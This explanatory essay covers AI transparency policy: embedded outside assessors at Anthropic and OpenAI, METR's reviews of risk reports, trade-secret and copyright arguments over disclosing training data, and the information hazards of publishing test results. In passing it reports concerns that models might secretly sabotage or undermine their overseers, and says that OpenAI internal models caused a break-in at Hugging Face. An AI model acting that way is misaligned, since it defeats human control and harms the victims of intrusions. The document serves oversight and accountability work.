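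- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for all advanced AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, so that they depend less on the company's word and can assess the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading providers.
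- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet possible, for technical and organizational reasons. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

An auditor working today therefore can't promise that the company hasn't misled them, however well the audit goes.

The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a model update.

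### Assessors inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go further and recommend that assessors work in the provider's offices with much the same access as its employees. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power plants, banks and meat plants. Sensitive material can stay in the building, and assessors can ask staff in person about anything odd they notice. But they will also come across secrets that have nothing to do with safety. The paper suggests supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before working for a competitor.

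The paper, from September 2026, divides the design of such an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather evidence? | From computer systems, staff and documents | Access equal to that of employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
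| How long do they stay? | A fixed time, a flexible time or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company likes, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of these beforehand |
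| What does the public see? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, to a senior safety employee, to the board or another oversight body, or to government | A named senior employee answers for the response; unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and in time to government if that fails |

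Charnock and colleagues would let the company read the report before publication and redact sensitive information, with "sensitive" defined narrowly. The assessor would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't cut a finding just because it was embarrassing. The assessor would also tell readers whether the redactions affected the evidence for the report's conclusions, so that they could trust a conclusion less if important evidence was missing.

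The company would then publish its own reply, stating which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had started work, with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November.

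| Assessor | Scope and time | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, by a team of six | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then a test of its monitoring | Independent publication, with possible redactions |
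| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception; six weeks from early December | One report, with possible redactions and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. Anthropic says its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication.

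Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in detail one set of terms for an outside assessor's access. Transluce's staff can use a few models, read their raw reasoning and examine selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

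The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. OpenAI's internal models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Transluce could tell the committee, but not the public, if it found that a similar model was deceiving its developers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

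Requiring confirmation stops Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact. But Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That makes it hard for a worried employee to talk to Apollo privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work.

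OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots still improve on earlier practice. Charnock and colleagues noted in their January paper on access for dangerous-capability evaluations that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

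### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reading Anthropic's confidential material before these agreements existed. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report, published in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly work against the people in charge of it. Two later reviews, of reports on automated research, show how much the public can learn from this arrangement.

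In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer reveal the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The company concluded from the survey that the model couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers, and therefore couldn't automate research in any field.

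METR (2026) examined the report along with material Anthropic had not published. It accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when one person is about 6% of the sample. The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before it could do all of that research itself.

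With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. An outside reader could not see the confidential material, but could follow METR's criticisms and check some of the later evidence.

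The review of Anthropic's August 2026 report was harder to check. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

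Nobody with only the public version could have discovered that difference, which is good evidence for giving outsiders the private one. But the public didn't learn of the difference until METR published its assessment on November 5, almost four months after the date it was assessing.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might well have interpreted that evidence differently,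 but other outside experts cannot see it.

### Can the public trust the trusted readers?

Critics say that METR depends too much on the companies it assesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

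Assessors can also depend on AI providers for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down.

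METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge. METR rejected Anthropic's reasoning in one and questioned whether the company had passed a warning threshold in the other. But it agreed both times that the risk was low, so neither review shows what would happen if an assessor wanted to stop a profitable model. A company can also end access that it gives voluntarily. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

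*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. They know the work well, but their organizations stand to gain from more auditing.

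There are also very few people who can do this work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could affect the public's view of two leading providers at once.

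Secrets can also leak from each assessor that holds them. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify. An accountant's opinion is useful because accountants agree on how to examine a company's books, but an assessor who approves such a claim is giving an opinion on an open scientific question.

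Cotra therefore wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers need to trust the assessors' honesty but not their judgment. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work. Scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous assessor from a friendly one, which is impossible if both publish only a verdict.

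Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows one way to limit it. According to the report, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that gave readers some of the evidence as well as its conclusions. Each company approved which of its confidential facts the public report could include.

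## The case for withholding commercial information

Supporters of provider discretion think a company should decide which commercial facts to publish, because it paid to discover them and its rivals would use them for free. OpenAI took this position in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. It described GPT-4's exam results and safety testing at length but withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, the makeup of its training data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

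OpenAI had previously disclosed more. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, and listed five sources of training text with the share that each contributed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that competition was a stronger reason than safety for withholding such details, but that safety would become more important.

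### What rivals could copy

Working out how to train a good model costs far more than copying a method that someone else has developed. A provider tries many data mixtures and training methods, and a rival who learns which ones worked can skip the failures. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley spent about $30 to reproduce part of the effect in a small model on a number puzzle. This confirmed that the method was worth trying, although the small model was no competitor to R1.

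Figures for training computation can also let rivals work out details that the provider did not publish. Training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If a provider reveals that it used 6 × 10²⁵ operations and 10 trillion tokens, a rival can estimate that the model has about a trillion parameters, and so learn how the provider divided its computing budget between model size and training text.

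xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the fullest version of the argument for training data in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against California. xAI claims as trade secrets where its data comes from, how much it has, and how it cleans and refines the data. A rival who knew the sources could get the same material. The rival could also learn from the amounts what its own collection lacked, and from the cleaning methods which data xAI thinks improves a model most.

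xAI gives the example of a model for legal work. Every developer can collect rulings from court websites, but one might also assemble briefs on common legal questions, and its model would do better than the others. If the developer had to name that source, it would lose its advantage. xAI says it makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and lets them see only the datasets they need.

xAI also argues that customers would get little in return. They want to know how well a model performs, which they can learn from test results or by trying it, while only competitors have the skill and the motive to use details about datasets. This leaves out researchers, privacy regulators and the people whose work is in the data.

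### Copyright suits

A provider that discloses its training data may be sued over it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its training data. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available online material. Meta may have had other reasons for disclosing less, but lawyers advising providers would have noticed that the earlier disclosure was used in a lawsuit.

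The law is unsettled, so even a provider that believes it has done nothing wrong can expect large legal bills. The judge in the Meta case held that training on the books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already disagreed on the question. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated copies of books.

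Withholding details of training data doesn't prevent such suits. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors brought three cases in November 2026 over books allegedly pirated to train xAI's Grok. xAI had published only broad categories of data. Once a case begins, a court can order a company to show its training data to the other side in confidence. xAI cites such an order, from a case against OpenAI, as evidence that courts treat this information as secret. But withholding the details still protects a provider from suits by people who never find out that it used their work.

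The copyright argument for letting companies withhold information is therefore weaker than the trade-secret argument. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from free-riding on a company's work, not to keep evidence from people who may have a valid claim. Helping those people is one of the stated purposes of the EU's disclosure rules.

### xAI's suit against California

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics. These include the data's sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California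 force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers can give ranges for the size of datasets that keep changing, and they don't have to list individual works.

California's AI training data transparency law, AB 2013, doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it has no exception for trade secrets. SB 53, a separate California law on the safety of advanced AI, does let companies redact trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

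xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and the next day published a short summary that it says reveals no secrets. It makes three constitutional claims: that California is taking its property without paying for it, that the state is forcing it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow.

The property claim has some basis in precedent. The US Supreme Court has recognized that a trade secret can be property, and whether the government has taken it depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep it confidential. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 applies to models released before the law existed, which could strengthen xAI's case. The claim may be weaker for models trained now, because companies know about the disclosure rule in advance.

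On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly in generalities. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, that their size was unusual or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company in this position must describe a secret to protect it, but it can ask the court to receive the details privately. xAI will have another chance to supply them.

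xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech, and found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from them. But there was little evidence yet on whether California was demanding more than it needed, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim. To suspend the law, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

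xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. By November 28 it had published no decision, according to Popular AI, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the main case until it is over, so no court has finally decided any of xAI's claims.

Of xAI's claims, the free-speech claim matters most for other kinds of disclosure. xAI wants the judges to apply the strictest constitutional test, which few laws survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry a broad free-speech ruling could also endanger state laws that require companies to publish safety information. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

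OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries under AB 2013 without suing. OpenAI's summary describes broad categories of data across all its systems and says that collection began around 2018. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts summaries like this, xAI will struggle to show that complying forces it to give up anything valuable. Accepting them would also mean that experts learn very little from the disclosures the law requires.

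### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed that under some conditions nearly all companies will reveal what they know about their products, even if no law requires it.

Suppose providers' models vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each provider knows its own model's quality, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. Disclosure is free and buyers can check it. If every provider stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. Every provider above 50 will then disclose to get a higher price. The silent ones now have an average quality of 25, so buyers pay 25, and everyone above 25 discloses. This continues until only the worst provider has no reason to disclose, so buyers are right to treat silence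 as a sign of low quality.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) showed that a cost of disclosure stops this process partway. The cost can include the profit a company loses when rivals use the information. Call it *c*, and let *t* be the quality at which a provider gains equally from disclosing and staying silent. Every provider below *t* stays silent, so buyers pay *t*/2, the average quality of the silent models. A provider at *t* that discloses gains *t* − *c*. Setting this equal to *t*/2 gives *t* = 2*c*.

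| Cost of disclosure | Providers that stay silent | Price of a silent provider's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20, or 20% | 10 |
| 40 | Those below 80, or 80% | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

When disclosure costs 10, silence is still a strong sign of a bad model. When disclosure costs 40, a provider with a quality of 70 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 30 instead of 40. Silence is then a weak sign of quality, because good and bad providers both stay silent.

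In the model, providers also have a reason to resist compulsory disclosure. When disclosure costs 40, a provider that can choose whether to disclose keeps 42 on average. If the law makes everyone disclose, the average falls to 10, because models still sell for 50 on average but every provider pays the 40. A rule that protects the most valuable secrets reduces this loss. If disclosure is voluntary, cutting its cost from 40 to 10 would reduce the share of silent providers from 80% to 20%.

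Several of the assumptions fail for AI. Buyers often can't check what a provider says about its training data, and instead of disclosing or staying silent, the provider can make a true statement too vague to be useful. A company that trained on pirated books also has far more to lose from disclosure than one that used government records, so its silence may reflect legal risk rather than a poor model. Customers can also judge much of a model's quality by using it, whatever the company says about the data.

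The most important failure is that the people at risk are often not the buyers. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, but they never chose the model and can't pay less for it. A provider may therefore never lose revenue for keeping quiet about such a danger, even if disclosure is cheap.

### The EU's training-data template

How much disclosure harms a provider's business depends on what the provider has to reveal. The training-data summary that EU law requires is a useful test case because officials designed it with trade secrets in mind. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and applies to open-source models as well. Providers must publish the summary by the time they release a model in the EU, but have until August 2027 for models released before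 August 2, 2025.

| Source of data | What the provider must publish | What it can keep private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones (more than 3% of the public data of that type, such as text or images); a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or sound | Suppliers, prices, contents |
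| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names not publicly known |
| Data scraped from websites | Names, purposes and behavior of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages); dates; types of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domain names, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether the provider used conversations with its models or data from its other services, with a general description of those services | The data itself, amounts |
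| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market; a description of any others | Prompts and methods |

Providers must also describe how they respect website owners' requests not to use their content, and how they remove illegal material. They don't have to reveal the mix of sources, and they give the total amount of data only in very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

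These rules protect most of what xAI calls secret. A rival can't learn a dataset's real size from such a range, and it learns almost nothing about how the provider selects good data. The developer in xAI's example could describe its collection of legal briefs in general terms. Licensed data, which is often expensive and sometimes exclusive, has the most protection. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about it because they signed the contracts.

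The list of domain names is the most plausible threat to a provider's advantage. A company that has scraped 2 million domains would have to name 200,000 of them, and a rival could then crawl any that the rival had missed. Small companies have to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that rivals would learn nothing important from such lists. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, believes that the big providers all train their core models on more or less all the public data they can get, so their lists would be almost identical. This is plausible for large public websites, which any company can scrape, but less so for the specialized sources that xAI describes. Open Future does not compare actual lists.

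The limits that protect providers also make the summary less useful to others. An illustrator with a small website will probably not find the site listed among the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but they are not required to.

### How good are the summaries?

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, which funded the work and campaigns for more transparency, have been searching for and grading these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five by January 12, 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that the researchers still had none to assess from leading developers.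 The total has since reached 80, and the EU has been able to enforce the rule since August.

The researchers score each summary out of 100 for transparency and for usefulness, then convert the scores to grades from A+ to F. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough, and the usefulness score measures whether people can act on it, for example to enforce a copyright. A clear, detailed summary could therefore score well on transparency but badly on usefulness if a photographer couldn't tell from it whether to contact the company.

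The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has grades for 64 summaries, with 16 still under assessment. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
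| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ for one, C for seven | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

The first four are small open providers or research projects, and all did better than the four large companies on both measures. Microsoft's Phi-4 received the lowest grades, a D and an F.

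The number of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. The researchers call their list of missing summaries preliminary, and they may have missed documents that exist. One summary can also cover several models if the same description of training data applies to all of them and the document names each one. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna has a graded summary, while its sister models Sol and Terra are on the missing list. A summary this hard to find is still a problem, because the Commission requires providers to display it clearly on their websites and wherever they distribute the model.

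### Secrets, legal caution or low effort?

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce good summaries, rich companies can too. That is a good answer to complaints about the work involved, but it doesn't show that disclosure is as low-risk for OpenAI as it is for Pleias, which trains on openly licensed and public-domain text. A provider using that kind of data has few secrets to reveal and little reason to fear a lawsuit.

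Companies that sell their models but have less to fear from copyright holders make a better comparison. Adobe and the image company Bria both have commercial rivals and advertise their image models as trained on licensed content. Adobe's summary for Firefly received a B+ for usefulness, and Bria's two graded summaries each received an A+. If competition were the main obstacle, these summaries should be nearly as vague as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which all received a D+. Three summaries are a small sample, and image models differ from language models, but the comparison suggests that legal caution matters more than trade secrets.

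There are also signs of low effort. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries have the same two grades, though they cover image generation, a small language model and the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. If secrets determined how much OpenAI disclosed, it would probably say more about products that gave rivals less to copy. The identical grades suggest standard wording instead, although grades this broad could hide differences. Bria's newer FIBO 1.5 is on the missing list despite the company's excellent record, which may be an oversight.

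Providers may also have delayed because each hoped another would publish a full summary first, as Open Future suggested in December 2025. The increase from 5 summaries to 80 fits that explanation and shows that the large companies could publish something without obvious harm. But their low grades reflect how much is still missing or vague, so the increase doesn't show that they could safely publish everything in the template.

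On this evidence, legal caution explains the pattern best, and low effort makes it worse. Real trade secrets probably matter more for facts the template doesn't cover, such as the exact mix of data and how it is refined. An outside assessor with access to a provider's records could test this by checking which facts left out of its summary would be new to competitors.

### Which commercial facts do experts need?

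Facts that would help a rival are not always the ones that experts need to judge risk.

| Fact | Value to a rival | Use in judging risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much of a published test was in the training data | Low | Shows whether a score partly reflects memory |
| Whether the provider trained on private conversations | Low | Shows whether the model might repeat personal information |
| Whether the provider removed material on weapons, and with what result | Low for the result, higher for the filter | Helps show whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or only refuses to share it |
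| Total computing power | Moderate | Helps in comparing models and applying legal thresholds |
| Details of safety training | Often high | Needed to check a claim that the training made the model safer |
| Exact mix of data sources | High | Rarely needed |
| Prices paid for data | High | Almost never needed |

A tester can measure how often a model resists jailbreaks without knowing anything about its training data. Supporters of AB 2013 sometimes overstate how much assessment depends on such knowledge. For example, MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarizes a court brief arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. The brief is more convincing on specific problems that undisclosed data can hide, including personal information, illegal material and test contamination.

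Experts need to know, for example, whether a provider removed weapons-related material from its training data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the groups behind the brief, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing some kinds of data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Removal matters most for downloadable models, because users can train these models to stop refusing requests but would have to supply any knowledge the models never learned. A provider can say which subjects it filtered and how much the model's scores fell without publishing the filter or naming its other data sources. Neither California's list of topics nor the EU template specifically includes those results.

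Whether to publish the amount of computing power used in training is harder to decide. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so regulators need a figure. A range would often be enough for the public, and would make it harder for a rival to work out the model's size.

Safety training is the hardest case because the details an expert needs to check a provider's claim can also help a competitor build a better product. If a provider publishes its test results but not its method, outsiders can see how the finished model behaves, but they can't tell whether the training caused the improvement or would work on the next model. To convince them of either claim, the provider has to show the method to someone.

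## The case for withholding information that could help attackers

A provider's secrecy about a weakness in its safeguards is harder to object to than secrecy about its mix of training data, because it may protect the public rather than the provider's own business.

Much of the information an expert needs to judge a model's risks would also help a criminal. The criminal may have access to the model, which can help someone with little training put that information into practice. A provider can't take back information once it has published it.

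*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, raises concerns about two kinds of hazard. An information hazard is a detail that helps someone do harm. An attention hazard is a report that may give people the idea of misusing a model in a way they hadn't considered, even if the report contains no dangerous details.

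### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI to study the risks and benefits as the models got larger.

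By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible the model's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already available, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda, so the fear of misuse was reasonable even though OpenAI hadn't seen it come true. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

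Holding back the model did not stop others from building it. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI had withheld the training code and data, but its paper on the model gave other researchers a good start. MIT Technology Review reported that Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

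People still disagree about whether OpenAI was too cautious. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, complained about how OpenAI now describes the episode. Brundage accepts that releasing the full model at once would probably have been fine, but argues that OpenAI couldn't have known this at the time.

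For several years afterward, providers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how withholding returned in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The evidence of danger is also much stronger than it was for GPT-2, when OpenAI could only speculate about what people would do with the model. Anthropic had shown that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself.

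### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The GPT-2 debate was mainly about releasing a model, but the same questions arise about publishing facts. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse research with how much it helps people trying to stop them.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they can use the information and whether they would have obtained it anyway. A skilled spy agency may already know what a report contains, and a careless amateur may not understand it. Publication therefore adds most to the danger from people in between, who can follow a method but couldn't have invented it.

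Defenders benefit from published information only if they can act on it. That depends on whether a fix is possible, whether publication brings more people to work on one, and how quickly the fix reaches everyone who needs it.

Publishing ordinary software flaws often favors defenders, because the software's maker can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days. Security researchers usually tell the maker first, wait for the fix and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that this reasoning, which AI researchers borrowed from computer security, may not fit AI. Nobody can send out a fix that stops people from believing a convincing lie, for example, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. A provider can quickly fix a flaw in an AI model on its own servers, but not in the copies that people have downloaded.

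Secrecy also becomes less valuable over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker will independently find a certain flaw. If a fix takes two months and the provider keeps quiet until then, there is a 19% chance that an attacker will find the flaw first, whereas publishing immediately would give every attacker two months to use it. But if no fix ever comes, the chance of discovery reaches 72% after a year, and secrecy may by then be hurting defenders more than attackers. With a monthly chance of 2%, the figure after a year is only 22%. How long a provider should wait therefore depends on how hard the flaw is to find, which is difficult to estimate.

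### What each kind of content gives away

A system card contains many kinds of information, and the balance is different for each.

| Content | What an attacker gains | What an expert loses if the provider withholds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline result | A hint that the model is worth trying | The most basic evidence of how dangerous the model is |
| Threshold | Almost nothing | A way to tell whether the result should have changed the provider's decision |
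| Test design | Little from an outline, more from a detailed attack scenario | A way to judge whether the test measures the real threat |
| Test items | Sometimes, hazardous facts | Evidence of how hard and relevant the questions are, and the chance to rerun the test |
| Methods for drawing out ability | Instructions for getting the same performance | A way to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
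| Safeguard design | A guide to what they must get around | Reasons to think the safeguards would stop a new kind of attack |
| Unpatched flaw | A way in | Proof that the flaw exists, how serious it is and whether a proposed fix works |

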